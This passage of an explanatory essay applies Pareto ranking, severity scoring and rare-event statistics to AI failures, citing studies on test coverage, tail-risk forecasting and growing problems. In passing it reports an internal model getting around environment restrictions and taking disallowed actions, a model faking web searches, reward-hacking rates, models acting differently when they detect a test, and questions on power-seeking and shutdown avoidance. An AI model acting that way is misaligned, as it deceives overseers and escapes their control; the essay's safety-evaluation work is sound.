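The older practice was stricter in one respect, since it required attention to every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the RPN, according to Quality Digest (2020). Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. Treating the worst events separately seems better than adjusting the scores, because catastrophes are then no longer ranked against formatting errors. However, this is hard to do for current AI systems. Developers train these systems rather than designing them part by part, and Touzet and colleagues argue that this makes it difficult to give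 strong guarantees about their behaviour.

### Sorting an agent's failures by severity

Severity can also determine who looks at a failure. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on an AI system that checks financial documents for an audit. They used four severity levels from a US military safety standard: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. Catastrophic and critical findings go to a person, while automatic tracking and occasional sampling are enough for marginal ones.

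The team generated 120 synthetic bundles of ten documents each, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements, for fictional manufacturing companies. Twenty bundles were clean, and each of the other hundred contained one planted error, such as a wrong total or a date out of sequence. The team also ran a clean version of each of those hundred bundles, for a total of 220 runs.

The monitors produced 10,453 findings, none of them catastrophic. The system sent the 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking and the 243 critical ones to people, so people had to look at about one finding in 43.

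This saves a lot of labour, but it is much less clear that people were getting the right findings. Of the 243 critical findings, 220 came from a single monitor that fired once in every run. It reported missing documents because the test simulator had counted hidden files created by macOS, which raised the expected number from ten to twenty. Boston and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that without that monitor people would have had only 23 findings to review. With it, nine out of ten alerts sent to people concerned a fault in the test rather than in the audit system.

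Nearly all the marginal findings also had one source. The audit system treated every document as an invoice, and one monitor reported this 10,057 times. Each report was minor, so the rules sent them all to automatic tracking, but the defect behind them was serious. Together with a second fault that kept the system from comparing documents, it left the system unable to find any planted error. The system reported no problems in any document, and the monitors' findings were indistinguishable between clean runs and runs with an error. The experiment therefore can't show whether the method would bring a real audit error to someone's attention.

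An ordinary Pareto chart of counts would have worked fairly well here, because the invoice defect accounted for 96% of the findings and was one of the first things to repair. Boston and colleagues identified it because the monitor fired so uniformly in every run, but the severity label on each finding did not help. A team that sorts by severity should probably rate the underlying defect, including everything it prevents the system from doing, as well as the individual findings. The routing in this experiment used severity alone. The full method also considers probability and how much of the system a failure affects, but a test of a single system could not supply realistic values for either.

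### The cost of the repair

Neither the harm rate nor the FMEA scores take account of how much work a repair requires. The *Pareto priority index* adds this. To calculate it, a team multiplies the savings from a repair by its chance of success, then divides by its cost times the time it takes:

index = (savings × probability of success) ÷ (cost × time)

Here is the index for the three chatbot failures. Yearly savings are the weekly harm multiplied by 52, and the other figures are invented.

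| Repair | Yearly savings | Chance of success | Cost | Time | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals | $52,000 | 90% | $5,000 | 0.1 years | 93.6 |
| Invented citations | $104,000 | 80% | $50,000 | 0.25 years | 6.7 |
| Wrong medicine doses | $416,000 | 50% | $200,000 | 0.5 years | 2.1 |

The order is now the same as it was by count, with refusals first again. Changing the chatbot's instructions might be enough to fix refusals, while fixing wrong doses might require a new source of medical data and months of testing.

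The index for refusals is 45 times that for doses, but this gap is misleading if the company can afford both repairs and has only one team. Fixing refusals first delays the dose repair by 5.2 weeks, at an expected cost of $20,800 (5.2 weeks × $8,000 × 50%). Fixing doses first delays the refusal repair by 26 weeks, at an expected cost of $23,400 (26 weeks × $1,000 × 90%). The refusal repair should still go first, but the advantage is only $2,600. The index shows a much larger difference because it also divides by the cost of the repair, which matters less when money isn't what limits the work.

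Using the index repeatedly poses a bigger danger. A chatbot with many small faults will always have another easy repair that scores higher than the dose repair, so the team could make a sensible choice every month and never begin the work that would prevent the most harm. The index also uses a fixed figure for savings, so it is only right for a problem whose harm rate stays about the same.

### Whether fixing minor failures prevents severe ones

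Some safety specialists would defend starting with common, minor failures even if severe ones matter more. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. His "safety triangle" supports the argument that if severe and minor accidents have the same causes, removing the causes of the minor ones will prevent severe ones too. Minor accidents are also far more numerous, so investigators have more cases to learn from. An AI developer could reason the same way about an agent that often edits files it was not asked to touch. A missing permission check might explain those edits, and the same gap might later let the agent delete a customer's database.

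Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, review the objections. Heinrich's original data no longer exist, so nobody can check the ratio. Fred Manuele argued that fatal accidents often happen without warning from lesser ones. Some studies have found that minor and severe accidents have the same causes, while others have found different causes.

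Yorio and Moore then tested whether less serious accidents predict deaths, using records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. Every type of accident did when tested separately. Each ordinary injury that made someone miss work raised the odds of a fatal accident at that mine in the following year by 10%. But a large mine has more accidents of every kind because more people work there. Once the researchers adjusted for hours worked and for the other types of accident, ordinary injuries were no longer a statistically significant predictor of deaths. Permanently disabling injuries still were, each raising the odds by 37%. So were hazardous events that injured nobody, such as roof falls and gas ignitions, each of which raised the odds by 2%.

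This is limited evidence, because the 2% for hazardous events is barely different from the 1% estimated for ordinary injuries, and the true figure for ordinary injuries could be zero. In a separate analysis that also adjusted for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the following year, compared with mines that lost none. Injuries therefore give some indication of the risk of death, though much less than a simple count would suggest. The study did not examine whether the accidents had the same causes.

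The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) described it as the worst American industrial accident since 1990. During the start-up of a processing unit, workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed into a drum and then burst out of the drum's stack like a geyser (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2025).

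The refinery's managers judged safety by its injury rate, which had been improving. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the site reported a "best ever" injury rate in July 2004. Six days before the explosion, the site's head told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". BP executives had considered intervening at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. Meanwhile, leaks and spills at the plant had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, a figure BP recorded but did not use to manage the plant.

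The injury rate mostly reflected falls and other simple mechanical accidents. Better handrails and stricter seat belt rules prevent such injuries, but they don't stop a tower from overfilling. BP's managers were in effect working from a Pareto chart of the wrong failures. EHS Today's *CSB* (2012) reported that the Board's investigators found that companies and regulators had again relied largely on injury and fatality data to judge offshore safety before the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010.

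But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board also found minor events at Texas City that shared a cause with the disaster. In the five years before it, the liquid in the same tower had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and in nearly half of them it had stayed there for over an hour. The Board judged these deviations "similar in kind" to the fatal one, though less serious. Operators did not report them, and managers did not look for them in the computer records. Since nobody was hurt, they would have ranked at the bottom of a chart of injuries or of harm already done.

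Whether fixing a minor failure also prevents a severe one therefore depends on the mechanism. An analyst can check by asking whether the repair for the minor failure would also have stopped the severe one. A working level alarm and a rule to halt the start-up would probably have stopped both kinds of failure at the overfilled tower, but no single repair would stop both falls and explosions.

With AI systems, a team can apply this test by adding a share of the severe harm to the minor failure's bar. Suppose the agent edits 500 files a week outside its task, and each edit wastes $2 of someone's time, for a total of $1,000 a week. If one such edit in 100,000 destroys a database worth $5 million, that adds $25,000 a week, and the bar becomes 26 times as tall. The loss would occur only about once in four years, so the team would have to estimate its frequency without having seen it, which is difficult.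 If databases were only at risk from stolen passwords, the bar should stay at $1,000, because checking the agent's edits would not protect them.

A repair can also reduce one kind of failure while increasing another. A chatbot made more willing to answer everything will refuse fewer harmless requests, but it may also give more dangerous answers. The team should subtract this added harm from the harm the repair prevents before comparing it with other repairs.

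## Rare failures that testing does not show

To rank failures by harm, a team needs to know how often each one happens, but it may never have seen the worst ones. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses. 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of producing that answer. If people use the chatbot ten million times a day, they will get the dangerous answer about ten times a day. Yet on the day of release, the team's Pareto chart will almost certainly have no bar for it. Weighting the chart by severity doesn't help, because a failure with no recorded occurrences scores zero however harmful it is.

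A rare failure may keep the same low frequency for as long as the system is in use. Regular reviews can reveal failures that are becoming more frequent, but they are much less useful for finding one that stays rare. A team that ran 10,000 fresh tests every month would still have an 89% chance of going a whole year without seeing the dangerous answer. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the team would need about three million tests.

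### The rule of three

Surgeons have the same problem with rare complications. In the 1990s, some reported series of endoscopic operations with no deaths, or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that this did not mean the risk was zero. They recommended what statisticians call the *rule of three*. If an event has not happened in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30.

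The rule follows from the chance of a clean result. If the true probability is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 3 failures in 10,000 uses. At ten million uses a day, the tests are compatible with anything from zero to 3,000 failures a day. The true number may well be near the bottom of that range, but the tests can't show that. A team could show the uncertainty on its Pareto chart by drawing a zero-height bar with a thin line rising from it to the bound.

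*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests. The table below gives the chance that a model with a given true failure rate passes every test. The first four rows are Kaur's, and the last uses the same formula. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

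| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Kaur argues from this that safety benchmarks are of some use but not sufficient. If a failure happens once in 100 attempts, 299 tests bring the chance of a false pass below 5%, and most existing suites are larger than that. A failure that happens once in 100,000 attempts requires 299,572 tests for the same assurance.

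These figures assume independent tests, but the prompts in a benchmark are often variations on a few templates. If a model handles one variation safely, it will probably handle the others safely, so each adds less information. By the standard correction, 520 prompts in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only about as much information as 153 independent prompts. This raises the upper bound from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but the bound always rises.

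The rule also assumes that any failure during testing would be recognised. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If an automatic grader misses half of a chatbot's dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The most doubtful assumption is probably that the tests resemble real use. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use, and the benchmarks may match deliberate attacks better. But finding no failures with one kind of prompt places no limit on failures with another kind.

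### Tests built from real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to close this gap by testing new models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on the new model's real conversations to check their forecasts.

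This also made the tests harder to recognise as tests, which matters because a model may behave differently when it detects one. A detector based on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An error of that size could move a failure from near the bottom of a Pareto chart to near the top. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which they may be able to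 fix.

Sample size is harder to fix. After GPT-5.4's release, the team also audited about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. By the rule of three, zero occurrences in 700,000 replies would give an upper bound of about 0.0004%. The team claimed only that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. Their bound is nearly seven times as high because they assumed the audit would reliably notice a new failure only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds. At ten million replies a day, a failure just under their threshold could happen more than 280 times a day. Williams and colleagues also warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

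### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

When a test finds no failures, a team can learn more by measuring how close each query came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) bases a forecasting method on this idea. Language models normally generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce different answers. The paper defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that an answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. If a model refuses a harmful request 999 times and complies once, the request's elicitation probability is about 0.1%. A test with one answer per query would almost always record this request as a pass.

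The largest elicitation probabilities matter most because a few queries often account for most of the risk. Suppose 999 queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and one query has a 10% chance. If users send each query once, the single dangerous query accounts for 99% of the expected harmful answers. A larger number of users will also send more unusual queries, so the worst query among 100,000 is likely to be more dangerous than the worst among 1,000, and the method forecasts by how much.

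To do this, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory predicts that the highest scores in a large sample will often follow a simple pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit this line to only the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score on the line where the share is 1/n and convert it back into a probability.

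Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and the tenth-highest is one in a million (10⁻⁶). These mark the top 0.1% and the top 1% of queries. If the line passes through both points, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about one in 460, and for the worst of 100,000 it is 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about one in 60. The team would therefore expect at least one user to find a query that works about once in 60 tries, although no test query worked more than once in 10,000 tries.

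Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote the requests. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model for each, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. They used test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

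The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This matters because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The baseline probably did worse because its curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, which reveal little about extreme ones.

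Some of the forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, against 2.4 for the baseline. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or about 3,000 times. Many of these probably involved tiny probabilities, where a large relative error has little practical effect. For example, a forecast of one in a trillion is a thousand times too low if the true rate is one in a billion, but neither rate would matter much over 90,000 queries.

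The method also worked fairly well on a different kind of failure. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various roles, such as sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior in more open-ended situations.

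The forecast gives developers an estimate they otherwise lack when ranking failures, but it applies only to queries like those in the test. If one use in 1,000 is an attempt to obtain dangerous instructions, ten million uses contain 10,000 attempts, and the developer should base the forecast on those 10,000. The researchers did not test what happens when users change their behaviour after release, as attackers often do. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, another test set of the same size could give a noticeably different forecast.

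### Measuring rare answers directly

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, because a model can calculate this in a single pass. But a harmful answer can take many forms, and estimating their total probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues reduced this computation with *importance sampling*. They altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, if 10% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them, the original's rate is one in 10,000.

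This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to give about the same estimates. With it, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

They also showed that testing one answer per query can be misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models with public weights. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered each request once, both complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Two models that tie on a small test can therefore differ when many people use them, and two failure modes that tie on a Pareto chart could differ in the same way.

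Small changes in wording also had a large effect. The researchers used another model to reword almost every request in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the model under test. Rewording one hateful request to the model Phi-4 raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate that is accurate for one wording may therefore be badly wrong for another wording of the same request.

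Importance sampling is more precise than the method of Jones and colleagues for a query the team already has, but their method is better suited to queries nobody has sent yet. Angell and colleagues point out that the two are complementary, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes the same about a similar technique. A team could estimate the elicitation probabilities by importance sampling and then fit the line to the highest ones. Angell and colleagues accurately forecast from 30% of their reworded requests to the other 70%. But this was much easier than forecasting from 1,000 queries to 90,000, especially as rewordings of the same request probably fell on both sides of the split.

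Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) avoids this requirement by splitting a rare event into a series of more common ones. Its program sends a model random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, the chance of passing six stages is one in a million. With as few as 200 prompts, the method estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But a mathematical procedure generates the prompts, so they are not a sample of what users write. The paper presents the results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the failure occurs in practice, so they are not suitable as frequencies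 on a Pareto chart.

Examples of a rare failure are also hard for engineers to collect and study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to produce conversations that show a chosen rare behaviour, such as swearing or switching languages. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples the original model until it has some real examples and then trains on those. If a failure is rare enough, even the sampling would be impractical.

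### Failures that nobody tests for

All these methods for estimating rare failures require a definition of the failure. Jones and colleagues use a rule to decide whether an answer shows the behaviour, and Angell and colleagues use a judge model. Neither method can find a kind of failure that nobody has thought to test for.

This happened at OpenAI in 2026 with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model got around restrictions on its working environment and took actions that its instructions did not allow, and the company's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, added safeguards and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." These failures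 were probably not very rare, since limited internal use revealed them. Existing tests missed them because those tests did not include the situations where the failures occurred.

OpenAI's public tests for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, leave some clauses untested, according to the Foretellix CTO Blog (2026), whose author spent decades checking the designs of chips and self-driving vehicles. By the blog's count, the general clause on whose instructions take priority has 47 test prompts. The clause that applied to one of the incidents, about when a user implicitly lets other material give the model instructions, has none, and neither do the four clauses on controlling side effects or the two on asking before an irreversible action. OpenAI measures the behaviour of agents with internal tests, which the count leaves out, but the company's own account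 shows that those tests had a gap here too.

On an ordinary Pareto chart, a clause that passed all 47 of its tests would look the same as a clause that was never tested, because both have a count of zero failures. By the rule of three, the 47 tests put an upper bound of about 6% on the first clause's failure rate, but there is no such bound for the untested clause. A team can tell the two apart by writing the number of tests beside each count.

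The Foretellix CTO Blog proposes a more systematic remedy, a *coverage map* that lists the situations a test could include. Its dimensions include where an instruction came from, whether the action is reversible, and whether the conflict arises early, midway or late in a task. With three sources of instructions, these dimensions alone give 18 combinations, and the team can see which it has never tested. The map is a good way to find gaps between known dangers, but it is less useful for a danger that depends on something missing from it. The blog also acknowledges that the map would not stop a model deliberately trying to defeat the tests.

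OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had already misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged what they missed to be low in severity. These results are encouraging for those situations but give little evidence about others. The blogger Zvi objected in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that the company had not explained how it would catch future behaviour it did not anticipate.

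Searching real conversations without a fixed list of failures is a partial solution. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. But that is a single, fairly common failure, and they showed this in retrospect. Old conversations may also not give a new model a chance to use its new abilities. Earlier models gave up when they met the restrictions that OpenAI's long-running model got around, so an audit of their work would have found no cases of this failure.

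OpenAI recommends starting with limited, closely monitored use, so that the company can pause a model when something unexpected happens. This is probably the best way to catch a new failure that is fairly common. But if a failure occurs once in a million uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has a 1% chance of revealing it, the same as 10,000 tests.

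## When a small problem overtakes a large one

A failure that is rare today may double every few months. The reasoning behind the Safety and Reliability Society's warning about such problems is probably something like this:

1. A Pareto chart ranks problems by their present size.
2. Some small problems grow faster than large ones.
3. A fix takes time.
4. Therefore, a team that follows the chart may start work on a growing problem too late.

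A Pareto chart ranks problems by their present size, but other methods also consider growth. Kepner-Tregoe's *The New Rational Manager* (2021), a management handbook, advises managers to judge each concern by its seriousness, its urgency and the evidence that it will grow. Concerns that are low on all three can wait. But if the list is long, the handbook says an experienced team should be able to pick out the top five concerns quickly and discuss the three criteria only for those. The team could easily drop a concern that is still small before asking whether it is growing.

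Some evidence suggests that AI problems grow at different rates. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm involving AI. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) found that the database's reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022, roughly doubling each year. Before 2023, self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the leading categories. Since then, reports of deepfake video have outnumbered those of all three combined.

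These figures are better evidence that the rates differ than of their exact values. The total also rose, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025 according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), partly because the press paid more attention. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), who edits the database, warned against reading the database's clusters as frequencies. One recent batch contained many incidents from Kosovo, largely because Atherton had decided to search the local press there.

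### Four sources of growth

The simplest reason a problem grows is that people use the system more. If use of a chatbot doubles, all its failures roughly double and their ranking stays the same. The ranking changes only if use shifts towards tasks where a particular failure is common. Suppose a company's system handles 10 million conversations a week, with 100 needless refusals per million, and 100,000 agent tasks, with 500 wrongly deleted files per million. That makes 1,000 refusals and 50 deletions a week. If agent tasks grow to 3 million a week and conversations stay level, deletions rise to 1,500 and overtake refusals, even though the agent is just as reliable as before. A team can often predict this by multiplying current failure rates by the volume of use in the sales forecast.

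A new model can also make a failure more common, and the increase may be sudden. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models exploited loopholes in tasks that involve using tools. The rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares the 13.9% with the 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without the same reinforcement learning (training by reward). The higher rate is about 23 times the lower one, or about four and a half doublings.

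It is much less clear that more capable models generally hack more. In one training environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a low hacking rate of 8% in a small model, and visible hacking appeared only in models that had also learned something about how the scoring worked. But *SpecBench* (2026), which compares coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests, found a smaller gap for stronger models, although the gap never disappeared. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concluded that recent Claude models no longer showed the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones. *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer a general effect of scale. A team should therefore expect some failures to rise sharply and others to fall with each new model, and should recount them after every release.

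Attackers and users also adapt. When someone finds a prompt that gets round a chatbot's safeguards, others copy and share it, so the number of attacks may double at a fairly steady pace for a while. After a fix, attackers look for another trick. If a chatbot has given users the right medicine dose many times, they may stop checking, and the next wrong dose will do more harm than it would have done at first. A chart of failure counts would not show this change, because wrong doses have become more harmful but no more frequent.

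Finally, harm can accumulate even if the failure rate is constant. Suppose an agent adds 50 wrong entries a week to a customer database, nobody corrects them, and each costs the company $1 a week. The entries cost $50 in the first week and $100 in the second, and by week 20 they cost as much as a steady problem of $1,000 a week. A chart of new errors would still show 50 every week. Simon Mylius, a researcher whom Booth interviewed, made a similar point about privacy, misinformation and the erosion of rights, where single incidents are not very noticeable but "add up to quite significant harms overall".

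Harm can stay small while a problem grows, then rise steeply. *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species* modelled the damage done by five mammals introduced to Japan. For raccoons and nutria, costs rose progressively with their numbers. For a squirrel, a mongoose and a civet, costs stayed minimal until the population passed a threshold, then rose steeply. Some AI failures may follow the second pattern. A few invented cases in a legal database are a nuisance, but with enough of them, lawyers can no longer trust the database. Even a chart weighted by harm would show very little until shortly before that point.

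### How long a fix takes

A problem's *lead time* is the time from starting work on it to having a fix in use. For an AI system, this can be an afternoon if changing an instruction is enough, or months if the developer has to train a new model.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless problem that grew. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and other creatures more and more often. OpenAI noticed the rise early but apparently did not find it too concerning, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. It later traced the habit to a faulty reward in training and removed that reward. But GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* explains. In the meantime, OpenAI told its coding tool not to talk about goblins.

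A stopgap like this can allow time for a fuller fix, and for many failures it may be enough on its own. It is less reliable when the instruction only hides a symptom or the model does not always follow it.

### When the lines cross

The *crossing time* is the moment when a growing problem overtakes a larger, steady one. Suppose problem A causes A failures a week and stays level, while problem B starts at b failures a week and doubles in every period of length D, its *doubling time*. After t weeks, B causes b × 2^(t/D) failures a week. Setting this equal to A and solving for t gives

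crossing time = D × log₂(A ÷ b)

The logarithm is the number of doublings B needs to catch up with A. If A is eight times as large, B needs three doublings.

Now suppose A causes 400 failures a week, B causes 5 and doubles every two months (about 8.7 weeks), and every failure is equally severe. A is 80 times as large as B, so B needs about 6.3 doublings to catch up and overtakes A in week 55. If fixing B takes 26 weeks, work must start by week 29 to finish by then.

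| Week | B's failures per week | B's share of the total | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1% | The team draws its first chart |
| 29 | 51 | 11% | Last chance to start a 26-week fix |
| 38 | 104 | 21% | B joins the group that makes up 80% |
| 55 | 407 | 50% | B overtakes A |
| 78 | 2,560 | 86% | B's cumulative total overtakes A's |

Until week 38, A alone accounts for at least 80% of the failures, so a team that follows the 80% rule has no reason to work on B. If it starts on B then, the fix arrives in week 64, nine weeks late. B's total rises from about 5,000 failures by week 55 to about 10,400 by week 64, so it more than doubles in those nine weeks. A team that judged the problems by their cumulative totals would wait even longer, because A's head start keeps its total higher until week 78.

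Severity can bring the deadline much closer. If each of B's failures does ten times as much harm as one of A's, A's harm rate is only eight times B's at the start. B then overtakes A in week 26, so a team that needs 26 weeks for a fix must start immediately. B accounts for 11% of the harm when work starts, the same share as in week 29 of the original example. The share is the same because it depends only on how many doublings fit into the lead time. Three fit in both cases, so work has to start when B is an eighth as large as A.

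The crossing time is much more sensitive to the growth rate than to the count. If the team has undercounted B and it causes 10 failures a week, the crossing comes one doubling earlier, in week 47. But if B doubles every month instead of every two months, the crossing comes in week 28. A team that can measure only the count or the growth rate well should probably choose the growth rate.

If A is growing too, the crossing date depends on how fast B gains on it. The ratio of B to A doubles every 1 ÷ (1/D_B − 1/D_A), where D_B and D_A are the doubling times of B and A. If B doubles every two months and A every six, the ratio doubles every three months, and B overtakes A in week 83 instead of week 55. If both double at the same pace, B never catches up.

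This arithmetic is simple, but people are poor at doing it by intuition. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports an experiment in which people estimated how many cases a fast-growing disease would cause in 30 days. The correct answer was about a million. When people saw the growth as a rate, 90% guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. When they saw it as a doubling time, 67% guessed too low, and the median was 256,000. When people instead estimated how long the disease would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was correct whether they saw a rate or a doubling time. A team will probably judge better by asking when B will overtake A than by asking how large B will be next year.

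Week 55 is a convenient deadline, but nothing sudden happens when B passes A, and a late fix is still worthwhile. Research on epidemics supports this. *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions* (Müller, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a new disease and delayed the start of countermeasures. Total cost, including the cost of the countermeasures, rose with every delay, most quickly before the first wave would have peaked, but late action always cost less than none. A week's delay increased infections by 7.6% but total cost by only 1.2%. The comparison is imperfect, because an epidemic eventually runs short of people to infect, and because lockdowns cost money for as long as they last, while a repaired permission check usually has no ongoing cost.

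### Whether regular reviews are enough

A team should not use a chart from week 0 in week 38, and the Society recommends regular reviews. Whether those reviews solve the problem depends on what the team does at them.

Suppose the team starts work at the first review where B has reached some trigger level. B may have passed the trigger just after the previous review, so in the worst case a full interval goes by before anyone acts. To finish before the crossing, the team needs

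review interval + lead time ≤ D × log₂(A ÷ trigger)

Under the 80% rule, the team wouldn't start on B until it reached 100 failures a week, a quarter of A's level. B would then match A after two more doublings, or about 17 weeks. A 26-week fix would be late even if the team reviewed the chart every day, because each review would apply the same rule to B's present size. With more categories on the chart, B might join the vital few earlier or later.

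With a trigger of 20 failures a week, the team has 37 weeks. The fix takes 26 of them, so reviews can be at most 11 weeks apart. Monthly reviews would be safe, but quarterly ones could be too slow. In practice the interval should be shorter still, since it takes at least two counts to see growth and usually more to tell it from chance.

The objection is much stronger for quick fixes. If repairing B took only eight weeks, the 80% rule would leave nine weeks to spare, and a monthly review would catch the problem in time without anyone calculating a growth rate. The warning about growth hardly matters for a formatting error that an engineer can fix in a day.

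### Growth that stops, or never starts

No failure can double forever. At most, it can occur every time someone uses the system, and it will often level off long before that. A common model of such growth is the logistic curve, which starts out doubling and then flattens towards a ceiling K:

B(t) = K ÷ [1 + (K/b − 1) × 2^(−t/D)]

If the ceiling in the example is 300 failures a week, B never overtakes A. With a ceiling of 500, B overtakes A in week 75 instead of week 55. Under the 80% rule, the work would then start in week 41 and finish in week 67, almost eight weeks before B overtakes A. With a ceiling of 800, B overtakes A in week 64, and the work finishes less than two weeks too late. So the plain ranking can still work when the ceiling is higher than A, provided it is not too much higher.

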